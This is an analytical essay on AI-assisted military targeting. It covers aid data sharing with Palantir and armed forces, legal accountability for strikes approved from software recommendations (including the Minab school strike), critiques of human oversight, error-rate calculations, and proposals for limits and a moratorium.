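Palantir's other customers are the harder part of the assessment. The company built the US targeting platform Maven, and in January 2024 it announced a partnership with the Israeli military for "war-related missions". None of these reports offers evidence that it has passed food data to either military. But WFP works only where armed groups let it, and a commander who believes its software supplier works for the enemy may stop its trucks. Due diligence should therefore cover what people in the conflict area are likely to believe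 about the supplier, as well as the contract's terms.

Devex described aid organisations as choosing between "data misuse and missed use". If the software helps WFP feed more people for the same money, dropping it would also lead to deaths. To weigh that properly, the agency would have to publish how much it has saved and whether another supplier could do the same. It would also need a plan for leaving Palantir if the assessment went against the company.

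### Aid data and parties to a conflict

In Gaza, aid data has moved much closer to the armed forces. Drop Site News' *Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid* reported in February 2026 that Palantir had a permanent desk at the US-led Civil Military Coordination Center in southern Israel. Three diplomatic sources said the company provided the technology for tracking aid to Gaza. Its representative sat in a room where staff watched convoys and distributions by drone, and data about them went into Palantir's systems. Palantir did not respond to the outlet's questions. The report doesn't establish that anyone has used the data to choose targets.

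Aid organisations often tell armies where their convoys are, in the hope that the armies won't attack them. This is a legitimate reason to share data, though it doesn't always protect the convoy. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, which had coordinated their movements with the Israeli military. Agencies can share a convoy's route for one afternoon while refusing to share months of records about who collected food and where, which reveal far more.

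A UN policy on support to non-UN security forces, published in 2013, seems relevant here. It requires UN bodies to assess the risk before they support an army or a police force. They may not give support if there are substantial grounds to believe there is a real risk that the force will commit grave violations, and if the authorities aren't doing what is needed to prevent them. If violations occur later, the UN must raise them with the authorities and eventually suspend its support.

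The policy was written with support such as training, transport and joint operations in mind, so it is debatable whether it covers data. It should at least cover data that would help a force plan its operations. A map of where people gather for food could be more useful to an army than a training course. But the policy doesn't bind independent charities, and it wouldn't have stopped the transfer of Rohingya data, because that went from one government to another. It also doesn't cover private companies like Palantir, even when an army is among their customers. When dealing with those companies, a UN agency has to rely on the Secretary-General's guidance on technology.

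An agency sometimes has little choice about sharing data. Drop Site News also reports that recent rules ban non-profits that won't give data to the Israeli authorities. Israel has said that it needs to know who works for these organisations to keep out members of armed groups. That is a legitimate aim, but the staff live under bombardment by Israel's army, and the Israeli government would hold their names. An organisation may therefore have to choose between leaving its patients behind and putting its staff at risk.

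An independent body could reduce that conflict by checking staff lists itself and telling the authorities only about confirmed matches with an agreed list of suspects. It would have to tell people why it flagged them and let them contest the decision, just as families in Jordan need a real appeal. The arrangement would require Israel to trust the body's checks and staff to trust it with their names.

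## Who answers for harm when a person approved a machine's recommendation?

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a house that software flagged as a command post, and the missile kills a taxi dispatcher and his children. The state, the officer, the officer's commander and the company that sold the software might each have to answer for the deaths, under different rules. A state can be responsible even if nobody committed a crime, but to convict the officer, a prosecutor has to prove what the officer knew and intended.

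### The state

The dispatcher's government would have to show that the strike was the other state's act and that it broke international law. The first is easy to show because soldiers act for their state, so a strike they approve is the state's act, whoever or whatever suggested the target. Under article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations.

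Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, explains that the target must actually be a military objective, but that the United States makes allowance for an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believed it was. Under the US view, the state has to show that trusting the software was reasonable. Good test results on similar buildings and a second source of intelligence would help show this, but a ten-year-old database entry would not. Failing to take feasible steps to verify the target is a separate violation. Human Rights Watch argued in March that the US military's own preliminary findings on Minab showed a violation rather than "a blameless mistake".

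### The officer who approved the strike

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, prosecutors generally have to prove intent and knowledge. An officer who sincerely believed that a house was a command post did not intentionally attack civilians, however careless the belief. *War torts* (Crootof, 2016) describes a broader standard, under which war crimes must be "willful", meaning either intentional or reckless, depending on the crime. A reckless officer realises that the house may well be civilian and approves the strike anyway, while a negligent officer should have realised it but didn't.

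Software can turn what would have been recklessness into negligence, because a high score gives the officer a reason to believe the target is legitimate. It also gives officers an incentive not to learn about the system's errors, since an officer who knows nothing about them is harder to convict than one who has studied them. But an officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong, has time to check, and approves a name after 20 seconds has consciously taken a risk with someone's life.

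Lawyers disagree about how this applies to Minab. Just Security concluded that an error rooted in an old database falls well short of intent. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building, not the base next door. It also found that the building was recognisable as a school and that US forces hadn't taken all feasible steps to check, NEWSru.co.il reports. The White House rejected the report. As these outlets describe it, the finding concerns the United States as a whole, so a prosecutor would still have to identify a person who was reckless.

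According to Amnesty International, if US forces knew that a school stood beside the base and attacked without precautions such as striking at night, they acted recklessly and investigators should treat the attack as a possible war crime.

A more realistic charge is dereliction of duty, a lesser offense under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code. Prosecutors need to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it. They don't have to show that anyone meant to hit a school. But Just Security notes that Article 92 applies only to uniformed personnel, which leaves out civilian analysts and a supplier's engineers.

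### The commander

Commanders can be guilty because of their own orders, or because they failed to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, which is called command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander such as a general can be responsible in this second way if they "should have known" of the crimes. A civilian superior such as a defence secretary must have known of them or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Just Security describes this stricter civilian test as the one for commanders.

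The "should have known" standard seems to suit software, since a commander who never asks for test results or follow-up reports should arguably have known what they would show. But command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate. Software isn't a subordinate, and if the officer who approved the strike made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the commander to answer for under this doctrine. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own order or policy was criminal.

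Prosecutors might have better evidence against the commander than against the officer. If one nomination in ten is wrong, the officer can believe that each house is probably a lawful target. A commander who orders strikes on 100 such houses can't believe that they all are, because the chance of that is about 1 in 38,000. The defence would reply that every commander expects some mistakes, and that expecting them isn't the same as intending to attack civilians. This is a good reply if the commander did what was feasible to find the mistakes, but a poor one if the commander dropped a check that would have caught them.

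Just Security considered command responsibility unlikely in the Minab case without evidence that someone had specifically warned commanders that the school was wrongly listed as a target. CNN later reported that warnings had been bypassed, which partly fills that gap. But those warnings were about old intelligence in general, so they are better evidence of recklessness about the target list as a whole than about the school.

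### The supplier

A company's executives can be complicit in a war crime if they knowingly help someone commit it. Dutch courts convicted the trader Frans van Anraat on this basis for selling chemicals to Saddam Hussein's government, which used them to make mustard gas. Knowledge is harder to prove for targeting software because it has many lawful uses. It is easier to prove if the company keeps updating the software after receiving credible reports of unlawful strikes.

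Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the United States shields military contractors from liability when victims sue them for selling defective products. Taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of the defects instead.

In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis, the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the closest precedent, a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims, reasoning that American forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against. A victim of AI-assisted targeting who sued an American supplier would have to overcome that ruling.

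### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for harm caused by a learning machine. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator can do this if the machine keeps learning in use, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

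Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, its programmers may have warned about its limits and can't control what it has learned. The commander didn't choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

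When a person approves a target that a machine recommended, the legal duty stays with the people who planned and approved the strike. But blame also depends on what each of them knew. If the developers, the commander and the officer each know only part of the problem, nobody meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, even though a person chose the target and could have refused. An army can close this gap, unlike Matthias's, by telling the reviewers what the developers know.

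Another reply is that an honest mistake by a soldier has never been a crime either, so AI is a problem only if it widens the existing gap in criminal liability. It can do that even if it is no less accurate than people. If an army carries out ten times as many strikes with the same rate of honest mistakes, there will be ten times as many mistakes for which no one is criminally liable.

### The moral crumple zone

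Someone may also take blame they don't deserve, or more than their share. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

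One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed operators that a valve had received the signal to close, but not that it was still open. Early accounts blamed the operators. Responsibility for the *Vincennes* disaster is similarly disputed. Crootof attributes it largely to automation bias, arguing that Aegis marked the airliner with a fighter jet's symbol and the crew trusted the symbol despite contrary data. The US Navy's inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had misread its information.

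A targeting reviewer is easy to blame in the same way, because the log records who approved the recommendation. It doesn't record who set the quota or who decided that the screen needn't display the age of the intelligence. But this doesn't excuse every reviewer. Someone who had eight minutes for a file and could have opened the evidence, but chose to spend 20 seconds, had some control over the result. Before deciding how much blame to assign, investigators should ask whether the reviewer had enough time, access to the evidence and the authority to refuse.

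### Blaming the institution

Crootof argues that the blame for Minab belongs higher up, with the Pentagon's flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not that process included AI. She compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. In both, people read ambiguous information as confirmation that they had a legitimate target.

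In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce such errors and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof says that under Hegseth the Pentagon scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This counts against the idea that protecting civilians makes victory less likely, though it doesn't prove that protecting them made the missions succeed, since better intelligence would improve both.

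Her argument is persuasive as long as it isn't used to excuse the software. She accepts that AI can multiply old errors and create new ones. A platform that lets a planner use an outdated entry without rechecking it is part of the process she criticises, and the department chose to buy it. Blaming "the institution" can also leave no individual accountable unless the records show who made each choice.

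### What investigators need

Just Security points out that a credible allegation is enough to trigger the duty to investigate under customary law and the US military's own rules. The facts investigators can establish depend on the records the army kept.

| Record | What it can help to prove |
|---|---|
| The model version, its settings and the score threshold that day | Whether a known fault caused the error, and who accepted the risk |
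| The input data, with dates and sources | Whether the model misread good data or repeated an old mistake |
| A copy of what the reviewer saw, including warnings | Whether the reviewer knew of a risk and ignored it |
| Time spent on the file, and reasons for approval | Whether anyone made a judgement of their own |
| Test results and reports sent to the commander | What the commander knew or should have known |
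| Fault reports and update notes | What the supplier knew |

With the original model and data, investigators can run the case again and see whether a newer photograph would have changed the recommendation. A language model may give a different answer the second time, so the army also has to save the original output. It has to preserve the database as it was, too, because staff will naturally correct a wrong entry after a disaster. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan recommends tamper-resistant records of every input and decision, and logs that name the people responsible at each stage from data collection onwards. Such records could make a software-assisted strike easier to investigate than one planned from memory and phone calls.

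Records of a strike are of little use if only the army can read them. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, calls for armies to disclose how algorithms contributed to a strike, and for independent investigators whom armies cannot refuse access, as in aviation. Air accident investigators aim to prevent crashes rather than assign blame, which encourages witnesses to speak. An army that adopted this approach would still need a separate criminal inquiry for anything worse than a mistake.

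Amnesty International USA reports that a Senate committee passed a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Minab investigation and two others into civilian harm in Yemen.

### What victims can obtain

For now, the families in Minab have few realistic routes to compensation. A civil court in Tehran held its first hearing of their case in November, according to *‘They never came home’* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster PressTV. A judgment there would be hard to collect from the United States. Iran also says it has filed claims in the US and in four European countries it hasn't named. NEWSru.co.il reports that courts have registered some of these claims and are still considering others.

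The main statute that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country. European courts will probably dismiss claims against the United States because states have immunity in each other's courts for what their armed forces do in war. Companies have no such immunity, but none of Iran's reported claims is against a supplier.

Iran is also considering the International Criminal Court. Neither country is a member, but Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. Doing so could expose Iran's own officials to prosecution, and the same UN mission accused Iranian security forces of crimes against humanity.

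Governments sometimes pay without admitting fault. In 1996, nearly eight years after the *Vincennes* disaster, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, or about $249,000 each. The agreement settled a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. American commanders also made small condolence payments in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the families had no right to them.

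In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposes such a right. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. Under her scheme, states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts of war, and prosecutors could still pursue war crimes. Crootof first suggested war torts for autonomous weapons, which can cause serious violations that nobody intended. The idea suits decision support for the same reason. If accidental harm is enough for a claim, the dispatcher's relatives don't have to prove what the officer was thinking or why the model chose their house, though they still have to prove whose missile it was.

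The details of a war torts system are unsettled. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, compares tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds and domestic courts as places to bring claims, and discusses what claimants should have to prove and which defences states should have. She prefers a permanent system to one-off bodies such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, which help only particular groups of victims. The states that carry out the most strikes would have to pay the most, so they would have the least reason to join. A country defending itself against an invasion might object to paying for lawful strikes on an enemy that hides among civilians.

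Crootof expects payment to encourage care as well as help victims. At the 1996 rate, 156 deaths would cost about $39 million. Rechecking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would cost $50,000 at $100 an hour for an analyst's time, so it would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 780 chance of preventing one strike like Minab. But $39 million is tiny compared with the American defence budget, and if the treasury pays, a commander in a hurry loses nothing by skipping the check. To encourage care, the money would have to come from the budget of the command that carried out the strike.

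## Is human oversight a sufficient safeguard?

Compensation and prosecution come after people have died. Armed forces rely mainly on human oversight to prevent those deaths, and many officials and officers consider it sufficient. Critics argue that a person's approval often changes very little. A third group would keep human reviewers but also limit what armies use the software for and how fast they use it.

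### The case for relying on people

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said during the war with Iran that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," according to Newswav. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, he says the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

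The legal argument for this view is that existing duties are strict. Whoever plans or approves an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. An officer who approves a strike on a school without checking breaks that rule whether the suggestion came from software, a colleague or an old map. ABC17 News reports that much of the legal framework for AI in war comes from older law about who is responsible for a decision. The American and Russian governments have argued at the UN that existing law is sufficient. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, described its tools as only a preliminary part of targeting. If the duties are sound, the way to address 20-second reviews is to enforce those duties.

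People also make deadly mistakes without AI. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, says there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. Semafor argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab, because software can compare satellite images and search public records on a scale that analysts can't match. Even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

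Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. Some of that unread material could have shown civilians near a target. An army that gave up AI might therefore leave its reviewers with less evidence.

In the best-known case of human judgement succeeding, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and didn't report it to his superiors. Keating suggests that people have someone like him in mind when they ask for a "human in the loop". But Petrov was judging an extraordinary alarm, so his case doesn't show how well people judge routine alarms when there are a thousand of them.

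These arguments show that a competent reviewer with time and evidence can be a real safeguard, but they don't show that armies provide either. Deptula's standard isn't secure even in written policy. The directive that requires appropriate human judgment over autonomous weapons is still in force, but officials can now waive the requirement. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that the Pentagon's January AI memo had "apparently removed" it, which probably overstates the change.

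### Green's critique of oversight rules

The most developed argument against relying on oversight comes from civilian government. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on matters such as criminal sentencing and child protection. They took three approaches:

- Some restrict decisions made *solely* by a machine. An agency can satisfy these by having someone approve every output unread.
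- Others insist that staff use their own discretion. Green replies that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score.
- The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which staff can override the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information. None of the policies defined "meaningful", and Green found little evidence that these conditions improve decisions.

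Green concludes that people can't reliably do what oversight policies ask of them, partly because agencies usually buy an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Police in London who checked a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were.

A second claim is that oversight rules make flawed systems seem acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Few people would let such a system order arrests by itself, but a rule that a detective must check its matches made it seem safe enough to use. *Humanwashing* (2026) takes a similar view of AI developers' assurances, and argues that people have come to confuse a loop through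 which information passes with a process that somebody controls.

Green also identifies a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges use a risk score to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score may not change any decision, it cannot improve decisions, and there is no reason to use it.

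Armies face the same difficulty when the ICRC tells them that a system's output may inform a legal judgement but never be its sole basis. They can resolve it by treating a nomination as a tip-off, but only if analysts then gather new evidence. The software changes which houses analysts look at, and only the evidence they gather afterwards can justify an attack.

Green's first claim is too strong for targeting. The experiments with officer cadets suggest that people resist bad advice fairly well when they can check it quickly, and Green himself cites child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a rule requiring oversight doesn't by itself make people able to provide it. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows what an army would have done without a reviewer to cite in its defence.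 But it is hard to imagine the Israeli military openly defending a list with a known 10 per cent error rate if no officer had reviewed the targets before they were bombed.

### The September hearing and the problem of speed

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or a supplier, and two work for organisations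 that campaign for a halt, so the hearing did not test the military's best answers.

People outside campaign groups share the concern about speed. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC17 News that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staff have to observe, decide and act. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, warned in Semafor that people could come to rely too much on the machine's output and cut short their own review. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, makes the same point about people who supervise autonomous weapons. It adds that an enemy can exploit this reliance by feeding the machine false data.

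Human Rights Watch concludes from this that an army is legally required to take feasible precautions and should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" that it then uses as an excuse. The argument applies well to the war with Iran, because the United States and Israel chose the starting date and the number of targets for the first day, but poorly to a ship under missile attack, where the enemy sets the pace.

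If Human Rights Watch is right, the law already forbids rushed reviews, as defenders of existing law also say. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether that rule protects anyone in practice. Armies mostly enforce it on themselves and in secret, so for now it protects civilians only as far as commanders choose to follow it.

### How many errors get through

The number of wrong targets that reviewers approve is the number of nominations times the share that are wrong times the share of wrong ones that reviewers miss. If a system nominates 10,000 targets, 10 per cent are wrong, and reviewers reject half of the wrong ones, they approve 500 wrong targets (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5).

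| Situation | Wrong nominations | Share of these that reviewers reject | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 nominations | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 20,000 nominations | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 nominations, with half the time for each | 2,000 | 30% | 1,400 |
| 10,000 nominations, but reviewers see only the data that misled the system | 1,000 | 5% | 950 |
| 10,000 nominations, after an independent check has removed 80% of the errors | 200 | 50% | 100 |

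All the percentages are assumptions, so the table can't predict what would happen in a real war, but it shows how each factor affects the result. If nominations double, reviewers who catch the same share of errors will let through twice as many. To keep the number at 500, they would have to catch 75 per cent of errors instead of 50, probably with less time for each file.

Reviewers who see only the system's own data may catch almost nothing, however careful they are, because the same data can mislead them too.

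Rejecting half of the wrong nominations doesn't prove skill either, because a reviewer who tossed a coin for every file would do the same. The coin-tosser would also reject half of the 9,000 correct nominations, leaving 5,000 approved targets, of which 10 per cent would still be wrong. A reviewer who rejected the same 500 errors but only 5 per cent of the correct nominations would approve 9,050 targets, of which 5.5 per cent would be wrong. An army that wants to know whether its oversight works therefore has to measure how many correct nominations its reviewers reject, as well as how many wrong ones.

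Even if AI makes fewer errors per target than people do, it can lead to more wrong strikes because it lets forces select more targets. US forces selected roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran, ten times what they could process before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Suppose that analysts working by hand nominate 1,000 targets, 20 per cent of them wrong, in the time that the software needs to nominate 10,000, 10 per cent of them wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors in both cases and approve every correct target, the manual process leads to 100 wrong strikes out of 900 (11 per cent), and the AI-assisted one leads to 500 out of 9,500 (about 5 per cent).

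Semafor compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison works if the number of strikes stays the same. But an army that can strike ten times as many targets may do so, and Semafor accepts that automation could then make deadly errors at scale.

Whether the software reduces wrong strikes therefore depends largely on whether it adds strikes or only brings them forward. If the army would eventually have attacked the same 10,000 targets without it, the manual process would have produced 1,000 wrong strikes, and the software halved that number. In Gaza, the software seems to have added strikes, because the army couldn't have found tens of thousands of junior suspects by hand. The evidence from Iran is less clear. Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days and called the pace nearly unprecedented, but Just Security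 notes that nobody can say for certain that AI made it possible.

### Limits on uses, tempo and scale

The third view is that oversight is necessary but must be combined with other limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from one "over" the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving each decision gives the most control but is the slowest, and as the volume rises, reviewers start approving decisions without properly checking them. Somebody with the authority to slow the system down also needs to examine the results as a whole, because a reviewer who looks at one file at a time can't see that 500 mistakes are getting through.

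Green's alternative is to move the main safeguard to this level. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then win public approval. Some uses would be off limits whatever their accuracy. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how reliable it is and on how much discretion the decision needs:

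| | Reliable algorithm | Unreliable algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needs little discretion | Mostly or entirely the algorithm | People, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |
| Decision needs a lot of discretion | People, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |

Spotting a new wall in a satellite image takes little discretion, so a well-tested program could do most of it. Judging whether eight expected deaths would be excessive takes a great deal of discretion, so people should decide, and software should at most supply estimates that have proved useful. The public approval stage is harder to apply because armies can't publish everything about how they find targets. A legislative committee with security clearance could review the evidence instead, but the people most at risk would have no say.

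A limit on tempo could be based on the number of reviewers. If ten reviewers need half an hour for each file, they can handle 160 in an eight-hour day, and the system would stop offering more until they had finished. A limit on scale could cap the number of strikes on targets nominated by software until investigators have checked a sample of earlier strikes. Neither limit makes reviewers careful, since some Israeli officers apparently had more time than they used. Both would need exceptions for defence against an ongoing attack, and commanders would be tempted to stretch those exceptions.

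American lawmakers have so far concentrated on the human reviewer. Just Security compared the military AI bills that senators introduced in May and June 2026 and found that almost all require some human control but don't specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, and one from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to study whether AI erodes its staff's skills. None of the bills systematically requires an assessment of harm to civilians before a system enters use, or limits the scale or pace of operations, though the military tends to resist limits on pace.

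Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would in some cases require proof that a system makes errors no more often than trained operators. Such a standard also needs a limit on volume, because in the calculation above the software was twice as accurate as the analysts and still caused five times as many wrong strikes.

In July the House and Senate were working on separate versions of the annual defence bill, which they usually reconcile and pass in December or January. The Senate version would require training in how to question and override AI, and a central record of failures. The House version would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that recommends targets or plans missions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". The revision would close an important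 gap, because the directive probably doesn't cover planning platforms such as Maven today.

A separate House bill from Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs would go further by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Such a rule would have helped with Lavender, since an informant's report about a particular man doesn't depend on his phone records. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated listing that labelled the building a military target came from human analysts, and a planner could have cited it as the non-AI source. The second source needs to be one that could expose the error, which in Minab meant a recent photograph.

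The same test applies to machine checks. Keating reports that Palantir has upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could catch an outdated entry, but a supplier's check on its own product isn't independent, and it adds little if it rereads the same database. A better check, run by a different team, would compare each target with public maps, new images and lists of schools and hospitals. Civilian-protection staff are the obvious candidates because nobody judges them by the number of targets they produce. Kelly has also proposed a law to protect the Pentagon office that does this work, whose resources have shrunk sharply since early 2025.

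### The proposed moratorium

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups that it helped to found, think that armies should stop first and write the rules afterwards. They call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". In Human Rights Watch's briefing for the UN exchanges in June, the moratorium would last until states:

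- keep unreliable data, and data gathered in violation of people's rights, out of systems that contribute to the use of force;
- keep these systems under meaningful human control, at a speed and scale that their users can mentally cope with;
- ensure that people make informed and deliberate decisions about life and death, and don't automate them in practice;
- require every system to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and disclose how they use it.

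In a broader appeal the same month, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) called on companies and governments to halt the supply of AI for the "kill chain", the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. More than 200 organisations and individuals joined the call, according to Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*.

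The case for a moratorium is that armies are using these systems before anyone has shown that reviewers can catch their errors, and a faulty system can do a lot of damage before a government withdraws it. A pause would put the burden of proof on those who want to use the software, as Green also recommends.

Military leaders object that rivals wouldn't observe a moratorium. Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles as one area where AI gives an advantage (Good Morning America, 2026). An analyst quoted in the same report said Russia has been willing to introduce AI faster because it cares less about civilian casualties. If only the more careful armies joined a moratorium, the less careful ones would gain an advantage.

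This objection is serious for a country such as Ukraine, which is fighting a stronger neighbour, but weaker for the American campaign against Iran, where the attackers could choose when to begin. Some of the military's examples also fall outside the proposal. Ross Coffman, a retired general, warned Task & Purpose about enemy weapons that would fire automatically when a sensor detected movement. Those are autonomous weapons, and a moratorium on targeting advice wouldn't stop anyone from defending against them. An army also has the same duties to civilians however its rivals behave.

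Another objection is that a moratorium could remove tools that protect people. That depends on the meaning of "as the basis for". On a narrow reading, an army could still use software to find a playground beside a target, as long as the software didn't supply the reason for attacking. States could make this explicit by allowing AI to remove targets from the list but not add them. Even then, officers might treat "no civilians detected" as permission to strike, which would make the software part of the basis for the attack.

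The moratorium would be difficult to enforce because outsiders can photograph a missile but can't see whether a planner consulted an AI model. The false report about the Chinese ship began with one analyst using a general-purpose chatbot, which a ban on targeting systems might not have covered. The moratorium could also last indefinitely because it requires systems to be explainable, and developers can't yet fully explain how large AI models reach their outputs. Supporters may accept that, but it makes the proposal closer to a ban than the word "moratorium" suggests.

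The arguments for a moratorium are strongest for software that nominates people as targets because their data resemble those of suspects. Errors are often fatal, reviewers rarely have independent evidence, and the people listed can't object. The arguments are weakest for tools that check old target lists or map where civilians are. States would give up less military capability under a moratorium limited to scoring people, and more of them might accept it. That limited moratorium would not have covered the school in Minab, which was on the target list as a building. A full moratorium might have slowed the planning enough for someone to recheck the listing, but US forces could equally have attacked the school from the same list without AI.

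### What due diligence adds, and what it would miss

Reviewers work at the end of a process that other people designed. Due diligence can examine the earlier decisions, including what the training labels mean, who sets the threshold and how many files each reviewer gets. It can also test reviewers before the army depends on them, by measuring how many planted errors they catch. The American procurement process does not ensure that these checks happen. In the targeting programme that Lugo and Davis imagined, no fixed step required anyone to verify that the design allowed for meaningful oversight before the programme moved from planning to execution.

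| Failure | Could a reviewer have caught it? | Could due diligence have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's training data reportedly included civil defence workers | Only one person at a time, with other evidence | Yes, by checking what the labels meant |
| Israeli officers lowered the score needed for a nomination | Probably not, because others set the score | Yes, if any change of threshold required a new test |
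| The Minab school was listed as a military site | Yes, by comparing old and new images | Perhaps, by testing a sample of the database |
| American commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | No, if the decision came from above | Only with a design that blocked the strike |
| A chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo | Yes, and officials did so just in time | Not if the assessment covered only targeting systems |
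| The Israeli army reportedly accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior suspect | No | It could have exposed the policy, but not changed it |
| A suspect left home before the bomb fell, with other families still inside | Only by watching the building until the strike | No |

Due diligence fills many of the gaps that oversight leaves, but only if those doing it are honest and have the power to act on their findings. Unit 8200 reportedly developed Lavender itself, so no outside supplier could have examined the customer and refused the sale. The army would have had to assess its own system under pressure from commanders who wanted more targets. Any safeguard has the same weakness if commanders can bypass it, as they reportedly did with the warnings before the Minab strike.

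Human oversight and due diligence do little to prevent a mistake when all the available evidence supports it. If an enemy puts military transmitters in a clinic to attract an attack, the intercepts will be genuine, the model may have passed its tests, and a careful reviewer may still approve the strike. Waiting for footage of patients could reveal the deception, but at some point the commander has to decide using the evidence available.

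The policy on civilian deaths is a different sort of failure, because nobody had made a mistake about the facts. The army's rules would have allowed the strikes even if the reviewer had been careful and the software had passed every test. To stop them, a commander, a government or a court would have had to change the rules.
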